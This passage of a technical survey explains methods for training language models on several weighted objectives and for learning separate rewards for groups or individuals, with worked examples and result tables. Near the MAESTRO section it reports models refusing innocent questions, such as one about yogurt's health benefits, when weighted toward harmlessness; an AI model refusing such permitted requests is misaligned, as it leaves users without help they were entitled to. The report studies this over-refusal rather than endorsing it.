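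Controllable DPO puts a target score for each objective into the prompt. It then gives each response a total that falls as its scores move away from the targets, treats the response with the higher total as preferred, and runs ordinary DPO. Unlike the loss derived above, it has no margin and doesn't divide by a weight. Yang and colleagues also set every target to its maximum, so they didn't test different trade-offs. Their figures are for controllable DPO, so they don't show how that loss would perform.

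*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) causes a different confusion by calling DPO loss weighting "a MODPO baseline". In Zhou and colleagues' paper, loss weighting is one of the methods that MODPO outperformed, so showing that a new algorithm beats loss weighting does not show that it beats MODPO.

Despite its similar name, MO-ODPO (multi-objective online DPO) is a different method from MODPO. It trains a single model that receives the weights in its prompt and learns from pairs of responses it generates during training. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that the model's responses to different weights overlapped too much. They added a term to the loss that makes it easier to tell from a response which weights the model received. With Alpaca-7B on 10,000 safety examples, this raised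 the hypervolume from 1.54 to 2.70.

Xie and colleagues mention MODPO only as a method that requires several separate models, and didn't run it. But their concern that a fixed dataset may contain few responses like those the policy generates later in training also applies to MODPO. MODPO's equivalence to multi-objective RLHF assumes unlimited data on every response. With a fixed dataset, neither the comparisons nor the margin corrects the policy on responses the dataset doesn't include.

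## Serving many trade-offs without a model for each

A service that lets users choose their own weights can't train a model for every choice, even with Zhou and colleagues' MODPO, which needs less compute. Lee and colleagues timed separate reinforcement-learning runs on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness in steps of 0.1. The eleven runs took 102 hours on an A100 GPU, or about 9.3 hours each.

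The alternatives reuse the same training for many weightings. A developer can train one model per objective and combine these models to match a requested weighting, or train a single model that takes the weighting as an input.

### Averaging the models' parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tuned one model per objective from the same starting model, then took a weighted average of the models' parameters:

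$$\theta(w) = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + \dots + w_n\theta_n$$

The developer can use a new weighting without further training, and the averaged model runs as fast as any other model of its size. With five objectives, they train and store five models instead of 1,001.

A network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good models could produce a useless one. Rewarded Soups assumes linear mode connectivity, which means that on every objective, the averaged model scores at least as high as the original models' average. This tends to hold when fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little from a shared starting point, and it fails for networks trained from scratch.

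Rame and colleagues found that it held for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on several writing tasks. On two summarisation tasks, they also compared the soup with separately trained models by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. The soup did slightly worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

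An averaged model can meet this assumption and still be far from the best one. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show why with a model that has only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The best model for $r_1$ is at (1, 1) and the best for $r_2$ is at (3, −1), so averaging them equally gives (2, 0). But $r_2$ falls four times as fast as $r_1$ when $y$ moves away from its best value, so the best compromise is at (2, −0.6), closer to the best model for $r_2$. Averaging misses this point because it ignores how fast each reward falls.

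Bone Soups trains its models on mixtures of the rewards. In the example, one model is trained with 60% of the weight on $r_1$ and the other with 40%. Averaging their parameters equally gives about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best compromise. For a user who wants a different weighting, the method finds the combination of the two mixtures that gives the user's weights, then combines the models' parameters in the same way. A user who cares only about $r_1$ gets three times the first model's parameters minus twice the second's, because $3 \times 0.6 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1$.

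This extrapolation has a cost in the same example. The table gives the weighted reward each method loses compared with the best possible model.

| Weight on $r_1$ | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.0006 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

Bone Soups moves the error from the middle of the range of trade-offs to the ends, where it has to extrapolate. Training on less even mixtures, such as 80:20, reduces this extrapolation. Xie and colleagues choose between 60:40, 70:30 and 80:20 after short trial runs.

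In the Bone Soups paper's tests with Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, the method had a hypervolume of 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 1.06 for Rewarded Soups. All the evaluations used reward models or GPT-4. Lee and colleagues later found that the Pareto front collapsed for some mixtures, especially 60:40, which also needs the most extrapolation.

### Mixing next-word probabilities

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combined the models' predictions and left their parameters alone. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), multiplies the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight:

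$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)^{w_1}\,\pi_2(y \mid x)^{w_2} \cdots \pi_n(y \mid x)^{w_n}$$

This rule is exact for whole responses. Each objective's best policy is proportional to the starting model times $\exp(r_i/\beta)$, so multiplying the policies in this way adds the weighted rewards in the exponent. The starting model appears only once because the weights sum to one. In the worked pair from the earlier sections, the helpfulness policy gives response 1 odds of $e^{2}$ to 1, and the harmlessness policy gives it odds of $e^{-4}$ to 1. Equal weights give odds of $e^{-1}$ to 1, or a probability of 27%, the same as training on the weighted sum. Averaging the two probabilities would give 45%.

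But a language model writes one word (strictly, one token) at a time, so MOD only approximates the rule by applying it to each next word. Suppose a response can start with "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" has two possible continuations. The first model gives the two "Yes" responses probabilities of 59% and 1%, the second gives them 1% and 59%, and both give "No" 40%. The rule picks "No" 72% of the time when applied to whole responses, because one of the models gives each "Yes" response only 1%. It picks "Yes" 60% of the time when applied to the first word, because both models give "Yes" a total of 60%.

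MOD must keep every model loaded and run all of them for each word, so two objectives roughly double the computing per response. The models need a common vocabulary but can differ in size, and Shi and colleagues combined models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. With three equally weighted objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging. It did slightly worse than MODPO on safety data, and worse than separate reinforcement-learning runs at balancing harmlessness with humour. Bone Soups later outperformed MOD in Xie and colleagues' tests, with a hypervolume of 1.24 against 1.08, while running only one model.

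### Giving one model the trade-off as an input

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a single model without reinforcement learning. They scored each response in a dataset with several reward models, added the scores to its prompt, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce the response. The model learned from both good and bad examples what responses with given scores look like. Few responses in the data scored well on everything, so Yang and colleagues also had the model generate responses to prompts specifying high scores, then trained it further on the best of these responses.

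Users give weights, which the method has to convert into target scores. With two objectives, any objective with at least half the weight gets the highest score in the training data as its target. An objective with a weight of 0.2 gets a target 40% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. Equal weights therefore set both targets to the maximum, which may be impossible to reach if the objectives conflict. The conversion requires knowing the range of each reward.

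Yang and colleagues reported that Rewards-in-Context needed about 10% of the GPU hours of separate reinforcement-learning runs. But when Lee and colleagues scored the responses with reward models that none of the methods had used in training, its Pareto front was far behind those of the other methods. The model had apparently learned the quirks of particular reward models more than the qualities they were supposed to measure.

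Zhong and colleagues put the weights into the network itself. Their method, Panacea, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameter matrices fixed and trains a small matrix to add to each. Panacea writes this addition as

$$\Delta W = U\,\mathrm{diag}(s_1, \dots, s_k,\; c\,w_1, \dots, c\,w_n)\,V^\top$$

Training adjusts $U$, $V$, the strengths $s$ and the scale $c$. Each weight in $w$ sets the strength of one objective's component, so changing the weights changes every adapted layer. At each training step, Panacea draws a random weighting and trains the model on the matching weighted sum of the objectives. Unlike parameter averaging, this trains the model directly on the intermediate trade-offs.

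MO-ODPO, the prompt-based method from 2025, also draws random weightings. For each pair of responses, it treats the one with the higher weighted reward as preferred and applies ordinary DPO. The loss depends only on which response is preferred, not on the size of the reward difference. If the starting model's responses hardly differ on the two objectives, the same response in each pair is preferred under every weighting, so using the weights doesn't help the model reduce the loss.

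This may be what happened when Lee and colleagues rebuilt MO-ODPO on Llama 2 with LoRA. The front was still collapsed after four passes through the data. The original experiments used a larger model, longer training and updates to all the parameters, and they produced a spread-out front. Lee and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse to their setting, not the method.

### MAESTRO

Panacea and MO-ODPO fix in advance how often each weighting comes up in training. Lee and colleagues found that no fixed choice worked for every pair of objectives. Of three options, drawing mostly balanced weightings gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, published in October 2026, changes the mix of weightings during training.

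The weights go into the prompt as a plain instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The prompt then briefly describes each objective, instructs the model to favour the one with the higher weight when they conflict, and ends with the user's question.

MAESTRO draws the weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to one. It has a parameter $\alpha_i$ for each objective. With two objectives and both parameters at 1, all weightings are equally likely. Raising both to 5 concentrates the draws around 50:50, and lowering both to 0.5 pushes them towards the extremes. Training starts with every parameter at 1 and repeats three steps:

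1. Draw eight weightings, generate a response for each, and compute its weighted score.
2. Adjust the distribution so that weightings with low scores come up more often.
3. Draw weightings for 64 more prompts from the new distribution, and train the model on the weighted rewards with reinforcement learning.

The second step is the "adversary". Formally, the model maximises what the adversary minimises:

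$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\,w_1 J_1(\theta, w) + \dots + w_n J_n(\theta, w)\,\big]$$

where $J_i(\theta, w)$ is the model's average reward on objective $i$ when the prompt contains the weights $w$. The adversary multiplies each $\alpha_i$ by $\exp(-\eta\, g_i)$, where $g_i$ estimates how much the average score would rise if $\alpha_i$ did and $\eta$ sets the step size. It could instead pick the single worst weighting, but that choice would jump around as the model improved. Keeping each $\alpha_i$ between 0.001 and 100 spreads the training over nearby weightings. The adversary also replaces raw rewards with something close to each response's rank in the batch, so an objective with larger numbers can't dominate.

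The adversary moves towards the preferences with the lowest scores, which are not necessarily those the model serves worst, as Lee and colleagues describe them. In the worked pair, the best policy for each weighting has a weighted score of 0.65 at a helpfulness weight of 0.7, compared with 0.88 at a weight of 1 and 1.96 at a weight of 0. The score is lower at 0.7 because the objectives conflict there. Using ranks doesn't remove this effect, since a response at either extreme has to rank well on only one objective. MAESTRO therefore gives extra training to trade-offs where the objectives conflict, whether or not the model handles them badly. Targeting the preferences the model serves worst would require knowing the best achievable score for each weighting, and finding those scores is the demanding part.

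The tests used harmlessness, helpfulness and humour on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and summary quality and faithfulness on Reddit posts. The GPU hours below are for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, and the hypervolumes are averages over five runs.

| Method | Models stored | GPU hours | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summary–faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
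| Bone Soups | 2 | At least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

MAESTRO takes 8.95 hours, about the same as one ordinary reinforcement-learning run. A developer who needs only one weighting therefore saves no time by using it, but it takes about half as many hours as a soup of two models and less than a tenth as many as eleven separate runs.

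The gains on BeaverTails are large compared with the variation between runs. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lowest weighted score at any of the eleven weightings was 0.76 for MAESTRO and 0.41 for Bone Soups. On summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups tied on hypervolume, but Panacea and Bone Soups had higher average weighted scores than MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soups without an optional final step, because the released code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. They also had to write their own version of Panacea, and they didn't test MOD.

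MAESTRO's plotted fronts also match or beat those of the eleven separate models. In principle, a shared model can't beat a separate model that is optimal for its weighting of the objectives, so where MAESTRO did better, the separate models were probably undertrained.

One test question was which animals the user could hunt for fun. The model listed animals when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about local laws and licences when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness.

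Two further checks suggest that the model follows the weights. A version trained on harmlessness and helpfulness produced most of a front for humour and helpfulness when only the prompt changed, while prompting the starting model covered a range four to five times smaller. MAESTRO also stayed ahead when scored by the reward models that no method had trained on. Scoring with those reward models also revealed a fault in every method's HH-RLHF results. With a high weight on harmlessness, the models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, because the weight favours whatever the original harmlessness reward model scores highly, and that model gave refusals high scores.

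The adversary's share of the improvement depends on the objectives. Compared with the best fixed distribution, the adversary improved the harmlessness–helpfulness front only modestly and the humour–helpfulness front much more. The rest of the improvement comes from training one model on many weightings with reinforcement learning. All of this evidence comes from a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote at most 128 tokens per answer, and reward models judged the answers.

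### One balanced model when nobody gives weights

Sometimes a developer wants a single model that does reasonably well on every objective. Equal weights don't guarantee this, because a high score on one objective can still make up for a low score on another.

*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) ranks responses by their lowest score on any objective. For each turn in a conversation, the method generates eight candidate replies, and a language model scores each one from 0 to 1 on two objectives. The reply with the highest minimum score becomes the preferred one and the reply with the lowest becomes the rejected one in a pair used for ordinary DPO training. For example, a reply that scores 1.0 for practical help and 0.3 for warmth has a higher total than one that scores 0.6 on both, but MINT ranks the second higher. This suits a person who values each response at the lower of its two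 scores, a preference that no weighted sum can represent. As with the max-min rule for people, the scales have to be comparable, so that 0.6 for warmth is as good as 0.6 for help.

Tu and colleagues tested MINT on emotional support, where the objectives were practical help and comfort, and on price negotiation, where they were a good deal for the seller and a warm tone. The table gives the average of the lower of the two scores.

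| Test | Before MINT | After MINT |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, single replies | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Emotional support, ten turns | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Negotiation, single replies | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Negotiation, eight turns | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The gain on single support replies is large, and both objectives improved. But the "before" model for emotional support was a Llama model that Tu and colleagues had already fine-tuned to imitate human supporters. Without that fine-tuning, the same Llama model scored 0.32 in the ten-turn conversations, slightly above MINT, so MINT's gain there mostly reversed the harm done by the earlier fine-tuning. The negotiation model was already fairly balanced, and its gain disappeared as the conversations went on.

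Tu and colleagues didn't compare MINT with choosing replies by their total score, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from using the minimum score. Training on the best of eight replies might raise both scores under either rule. The same language model also chose the training pairs and judged the results.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues change the training steps but not how the pairs are chosen. Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, builds on an older algorithm that looks for a parameter change that improves every objective at once. Each objective has its own DPO loss, and the gradient of each loss is the direction in which it rises fastest. Suppose the gradients are (4, 1) and (−1, 1). Stepping against their plain average, (1.5, 1), lowers the first loss but raises the second. The older algorithm instead finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. Here that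 vector is (0, 1), with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and stepping against it lowers both losses equally.

The older algorithm stalls when one objective is nearly optimized, because that objective's tiny gradient gets almost all the weight. MGDA-Decoupled therefore divides each gradient by its loss before choosing the weights, then applies the weights to the original gradients. This gives more influence to objectives that seem further from their best value, but no longer guarantees that every objective improves. If the first loss in the example were four times the second, the weights would be about 0.6 and 0.4, and the step would raise the second loss. The two algorithms may differ little in practice, since all DPO losses start at the same value.

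The measured gains are small too. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained on four objectives from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o compare the answers with the best responses in the dataset. With Gemma-2-2b, MGDA-Decoupled raised the net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 percentage points over the starting model. That is equivalent to turning a loss into a win in about one comparison in 90, since each reversal counts twice. No other method they tried improved significantly on the starting model, but this doesn't show that MGDA-Decoupled is better than equal weights. With the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gain was 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 for a simpler variant. They note that their starting models were already well trained and that some of the objectives, such as honesty and truthfulness, overlap. Gains might be larger with objectives that conflict more, but they haven't tested this.

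A developer who can't retrain the model can balance different values while it generates text. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) presents RMOD, which finds the least favourable weights on those values for each block of text and chooses a continuation that scores well under them. RMOD took less than 4.5% longer than similar methods with fixed weights. In a test with up to ten values, it consistently beat equal weights on the worst-scoring value, though both methods did worse as the number of values grew.

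### Choosing a method and recognising failure

A front can collapse even when training works, if the rewards conflict little. On one pair of summarisation rewards, MAESTRO gave nearly the same responses at every weighting, but models trained separately for each weighting also differed little. The two rewards ranked responses almost independently, so improving one didn't require giving up much of the other. To find out whether the method is at fault, a developer can train one model at each extreme weighting and check whether they differ.

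Summary statistics can also hide a model that ignores the weights. Lee and colleagues report the gap between a model's best and worst weighted scores, but warn that this gap can be small because the model responds the same way to everyone. It's safer to vary the weights in small steps, plot the scores at each step, and repeat the scoring with reward models not used in training.

| Situation | Method to try | How failure shows |
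|---|---|---|
| A few weightings, known in advance | A separate MODPO run for each | Costs rise with every new weighting |
| One model per objective already exists, all from the same starting model | Rewarded Soups | The averaged model scores below the average of the originals |
| As above, but middle weightings matter most and retraining is possible | Bone Soups | The front collapses for some training mixtures, or extreme weightings do badly |
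| The models differ in size but share a vocabulary | MOD | Responses are slow, or open in a way that suits every model and continue in a way that suits only one |
| Scored responses exist, but reinforcement learning isn't practical | Rewards-in-Context | Few distinct trade-offs, and scores that drop under new reward models |
| Users can ask for any weighting | MAESTRO | Responses barely change with the stated weights, although models trained at the extremes differ |
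| No weights, and every response must be acceptable on each objective | MINT | The weaker score rises only according to the judge used in training |
| No weights, and separate comparisons for each objective | MGDA-Decoupled | No clear gain over equal weights |
| No weights, and no retraining | RMOD | The worst score falls as the developer adds objectives |

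## Learning separate rewards for groups and individuals

Methods that weight objectives are little help with the college chatbot, because its students disagree about what is helpful. Its developer could instead learn a separate reward for each group or each person. If richer students get A and poorer students get C, average utility is 0.84. It is 0.69 if everyone gets B, the best single response, and 0.64 if everyone gets A, which ranks first in pooled comparisons when choices are decisive.

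To get this gain, the developer has to learn the separate rewards, and the chatbot has to identify which one applies to the person asking. The method for learning these rewards depends on whether the data records each annotator's group, only an identifier for each annotator, or nothing about the annotators.

### What mistaken identity costs

Suppose the chatbot misidentifies a share $e$ of the students in each group. A richer student who gets C instead of A loses 0.30, and a poorer student who gets A instead of C loses 1.00. Average utility is then

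$$0.84 - e\,(0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 1.00) = 0.84 - 0.44e$$

The average is 0.80 with 10% errors and 0.75 with 20%. At 34%, it is no higher than if everyone got B. Richer students stop benefiting much sooner, once the chatbot misjudges more than one in six of them.

The average can also hide one-sided errors. A chatbot that treats students as rich unless it sees clear signs otherwise could miss three-quarters of the poorer students, who would then get nothing, and still match B's average of 0.69.

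A chatbot can do better if it can estimate how likely a student is to be poorer. Option A has the highest expected utility when that probability is below 10%, B when it is between 10% and 31%, and C when it is above 31%. The chatbot could also just ask whether the student wants to hear about financial aid.

### Known groups and the max-min rule

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, began by proving that a pooled reward must differ from the rewards of distinctive groups. Suppose that each reward is a weighted sum of features of the response. Let $\phi^*$ be the feature weights that fit the pooled comparisons, $\phi_u^*$ those that fit group $u$, and $\eta(u)$ the group's share of the data. Then

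$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

where $D$ is the maximum size of the features and $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's choices differ from other people's. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the same for both, so the bound for a group that supplies 20% of the data is four times the bound for the other 80%. Chakraborty and colleagues then showed that a policy trained on the pooled reward must fall short of the group's own ideal policy, and that the minimum shortfall grows with the group's distinctiveness and shrinks with its size.

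They overstate this result by calling it an impossibility result for training on a single reward. No single policy, including the one they propose, can be ideal for two groups that want different things. Their policy is also optimal for a single reward that weights the groups suitably. In the college example without a KL penalty, the max-min mixture of B and C is optimal for a reward that gives poorer students 31% of the weight instead of 20%. The theorem is a good argument against pooling comparisons, but not against combining the groups' rewards after learning them separately.

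The proposed algorithm applies the max-min rule, which puts the worst-off group first:

1. Fit a reward model to each group's comparisons.
2. Estimate each group's average reward under the current policy.
3. Take a reinforcement-learning step that raises the lowest of these averages, with the usual KL penalty.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

As with any use of the max-min rule, the result depends partly on how the developer aligns the groups' reward scales.

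Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews written by GPT-2. In their simulated data, 80% of the preferences were for positive reviews and 20% were for short ones. This was an easy case, since a review can be both. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the max-min policy produced reviews that were positive and short.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The table shows results for one of three pairs of groups. Accuracy is how often a single pooled reward model predicted a group's choices, and the win rate is how often the trained policy beat the starting model.

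| Method and mix of annotators | Accuracy, first group | Accuracy, second group | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| Max-min, 1:1 | – | – | 58% | 60% |

With a majority of only two to one, the pooled reward's accuracy for the minority fell below chance. The evidence for the max-min policy is weaker. Its rewards came from an even mix of annotators, so it is fairest to compare it with the baseline in the first row. It beat that baseline for all six groups in the three pairs, but five of the gains were 3 points or less, and the evaluation used only 50 prompts.

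Group Robust Preference Optimization applies a similar idea to DPO. According to Brodkey and colleagues, it gives the policy a group label and minimises the largest DPO loss of any group. It shares the abbreviation GRPO with an unrelated reinforcement-learning method. A group whose choices are hard to predict can keep the largest loss throughout training, so the method may do little for another group that is still far from its own best result.

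Groups may also share objectives and differ only in how they weight them. Shapira, Xiong and Singh's *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* describes a method for this case that can maximise the worst-served objective or seek consensus between groups. It breaks the problem into a series of ordinary weighted-sum problems, which take much less computation to solve.

### Groups that overlap

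Groups overlap. A student can be poor, a veteran and the first in her family to attend college. If each group has its own policy, it's unclear which one she should get. Training a policy for every combination of $K$ groups could require $2^K$ policies, most of them trained on very little data.

Brodkey and colleagues proposed a solution in October 2026, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). It works with a fixed list of responses to a single prompt and needs only one comparison from each annotator. For every group it keeps a lottery, which is a probability for each response, and a weight. Training repeats these steps:

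1. When an annotator arrives, mix the lotteries of all the groups they belong to, giving more influence to groups with higher weights.
2. Draw one response from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and ask the annotator to compare them.
3. In each of the annotator's groups, shift the lottery towards the winner and away from the loser.
4. Raise a group's weight if its own lottery seems to do better than the mixture, and lower it if it seems to do worse.

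The final policy averages the mixtures from every round, so someone who belongs to several groups gets one lottery that reflects all of them.

The guarantee covers all the groups at once. Within each group, no fixed lottery can beat the policy by more than a small margin in pairwise comparisons. With $m$ responses, $T$ annotators and a group that makes up a share $p_k$ of the population, that margin shrinks roughly as

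$$\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\,(\tau + \log K)}{T\,p_k}}$$

where $\tau$ limits how far any lottery may move from a shared starting point. Four times as many annotators halve the margin. Adding groups costs little, because $K$ enters only through its logarithm, but small groups need a large $T$.

As the margin approaches zero, each group's distortion, measured against the best fixed lottery for that group, falls to at most the level unavoidable for a whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite response, the distortion approaches 1. Both groups in the college example have a shared favourite, so GLHF would learn to give A to richer students and C to poorer ones. But this requires labels that are informative about preferences. Brodkey and colleagues proved that without them, no method can improve on the worst-case figure.

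The researchers tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. One of the six overlapping groups included everyone, and the others were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a single simulated comparison for training, then used other people's ratings to measure utility.

| Policy | Worst-group distortion |
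|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 |
| All four coffees equally often, no training | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

The worst-served group lost about 7% of its achievable utility under GLHF and 22% under Nash learning. The untrained policy did almost as well as GLHF, so much of GLHF's advantage over Nash learning came from avoiding the harm that training for the whole population did to some groups. The simulated annotators always chose the coffee they had rated higher, and the theory offers no guarantee in that setting. When their choices were hesitant ($s = 4$), the gap was similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning.

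In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue as each one. GLHF scored 1.07 and Nash learning 1.36. The untrained policy did much worse here, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. Neither test involved training a language model to write responses, so the experiments support GLHF only as a way to choose among existing answers.

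### Finding groups by expectation-maximisation

A developer who has annotator identifiers but no groups can look for people who make similar choices. Expectation-maximisation (EM) finds the groups and fits their rewards together:

1. Choose a number of types $K$, and start with $K$ different rewards and a guess at how common each type is.
2. For each annotator, calculate the probability that they belong to each type, given all their choices.
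3. Refit each reward to everyone's comparisons, counting each annotator in proportion to their probability of belonging to that type. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

If $\eta_k$ is the share of type $k$, the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to it is

$$q_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j \sigma\big(r_k(y_w^j) - r_k(y_l^j)\big)}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j \sigma\big(r_l(y_w^j) - r_l(y_l^j)\big)}$$

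where $j$ runs over the annotator's comparisons. Suppose the first type picks A over C 90% of the time, the second picks C over A 90% of the time, and the current shares are 80% and 20%. An annotator who picks C once has a 69% chance of belonging to the second type. One who picks C in three out of four comparisons has a 95% chance. Identifiers matter because they let the developer multiply the evidence from one person's choices.

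Each round of EM fits the data at least as well as the last, but the algorithm can settle on a poor grouping, so developers usually run it from several starting points. They also have to choose the number of types, $K$. If $K$ is too small, groups with different preferences share a reward, and if it is too large, a type may consist of careless annotators.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues grouped their driving recordings in the same way. Chakraborty and colleagues use a simpler version that assigns each annotator only to the one type that fits best. With 60 simulated annotators from two groups, this version assigned everyone correctly after four rounds.

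Real annotators are harder to separate. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used comparisons of Reddit post summaries made by 21 people. They learned a vector for each person, split the people into two clusters and fitted a reward model to each cluster. The cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, and a pooled model predicted 52.1%. All three barely beat a coin flip, so the results are better evidence that the reward models were weak than that clustering does or doesn't help. The paper also doesn't report the pooled model's accuracy on each cluster, which would be the fair comparison.

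### Training a policy for each type directly

EM also works with DPO. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that infers hidden types while training a policy for each one. The change follows from the DPO identity, which lets $\beta g_k(y)$, the scaled log-ratio of type $k$'s policy, stand in for that type's reward. The second step of EM then uses the policies themselves to judge who belongs to which type, and the third step trains each policy on a weighted DPO loss:

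$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_k) = -\sum_i q_{ik} \sum_j \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g_k(y_w^j) - g_k(y_l^j)\big]\Big)$$

An annotator with a 95% chance of belonging to the second type therefore has 19 times as much influence on the second policy as on the first. The developer gets one policy per type and needs no separate reward models.

Chidambaram and colleagues also argue that comparing two responses at a time may not give enough information to separate the types, and suggest asking about three at once. For example, the two crowds used earlier to show the limits of proportional rules produce identical pairwise results. Asking each person for a favourite among all three responses would separate the crowds, because a fifth of one would choose B and nobody in the other would.

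### A position for each person

People don't have to fall into a few types. Variational preference learning, from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describes each person by a vector of numbers, $z$. One network, the encoder, reads a person's comparisons $D_i$ and outputs a probability distribution $q$ over possible values of $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input. Training maximises

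$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_i)}\Big[\sum_j \log \sigma\big(r(y_w^j, z) - r(y_l^j, z)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term favors vectors that explain the person's choices. The second keeps the distribution close to a standard one, $p(z)$, unless the choices are good evidence for a different distribution. Someone with few comparisons therefore gets a reward close to the typical one. A new user needs no retraining, because the encoder only has to process their comparisons.

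*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* also has a network infer a new person's reward from example comparisons. It proves that, for a transformer with a single simplified layer, even unlimited comparisons can leave an error for people unlike those in the training data. That layer summarises a person's choices in a way that isn't proportional to their reward, then estimates the reward with one fixed linear formula. Ordinary logistic regression on the same features doesn't have this problem, so the error comes from that network rather than from comparisons in general. The paper proposes recording response times as well, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

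### Shared components and personal weights

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analysed how much data personal rewards require. They assume that everyone judges responses on the same $k$ learned qualities, $\psi(x,y)$, but gives them different weights:

$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \psi(x,y)$$

The developer learns $\psi$ from everyone's comparisons and $\theta_i$ from person $i$'s own comparisons. If a language model represents each response with 4,096 numbers, separate linear rewards for 1,000 people would need about 4.1 million parameters. Using 10 shared qualities reduces the total to about 51,000. For a new person, the developer keeps $\psi$ fixed and fits only 10 numbers.

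Sharing doesn't remove the need for data from each person. Park and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{k/N_p}$, where $N_p$ is the number of comparisons per person. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons from each person, however many other people contribute. The method also needs diverse annotators. If none of them cares about financial aid, the shared qualities may not include it.

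Since a separate language model for each person would be impractical, Park and colleagues also analysed methods that group people into clusters, including one that combines DPO with EM. Their bound shows that more clusters fit each person better but make the rewards harder to estimate, because each reward is learned from less data.

Personal weights can represent people who don't fit well into any cluster. For example, a student whose utilities are a weighted average of a richer student's (75%) and a poorer student's (25%) values A at 0.60, B at 0.68 and C at 0.63, so she prefers B. A developer who used two clusters would put her in one of them and give her A or C.

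Learned components resemble objectives that developers define by hand, such as helpfulness, but developers don't need to know beforehand what people disagree about. However, it may be unclear what a learned component means. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, builds on low-rank reward modelling, a method of this kind by Bose and colleagues. Their original version allows only non-negative weights. Freedman also allows negative weights, so that the model can represent one person disliking a quality that another wants.

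Freedman uses the personal rewards as a jury to make shared decisions. A language model proposes several responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, because near-duplicate responses don't change its result. When values shift, the developer asks new people a small selection of the original questions and fits only their weights. This is meant to avoid locking a society into the values it held when the model was trained, without fully retraining the model.

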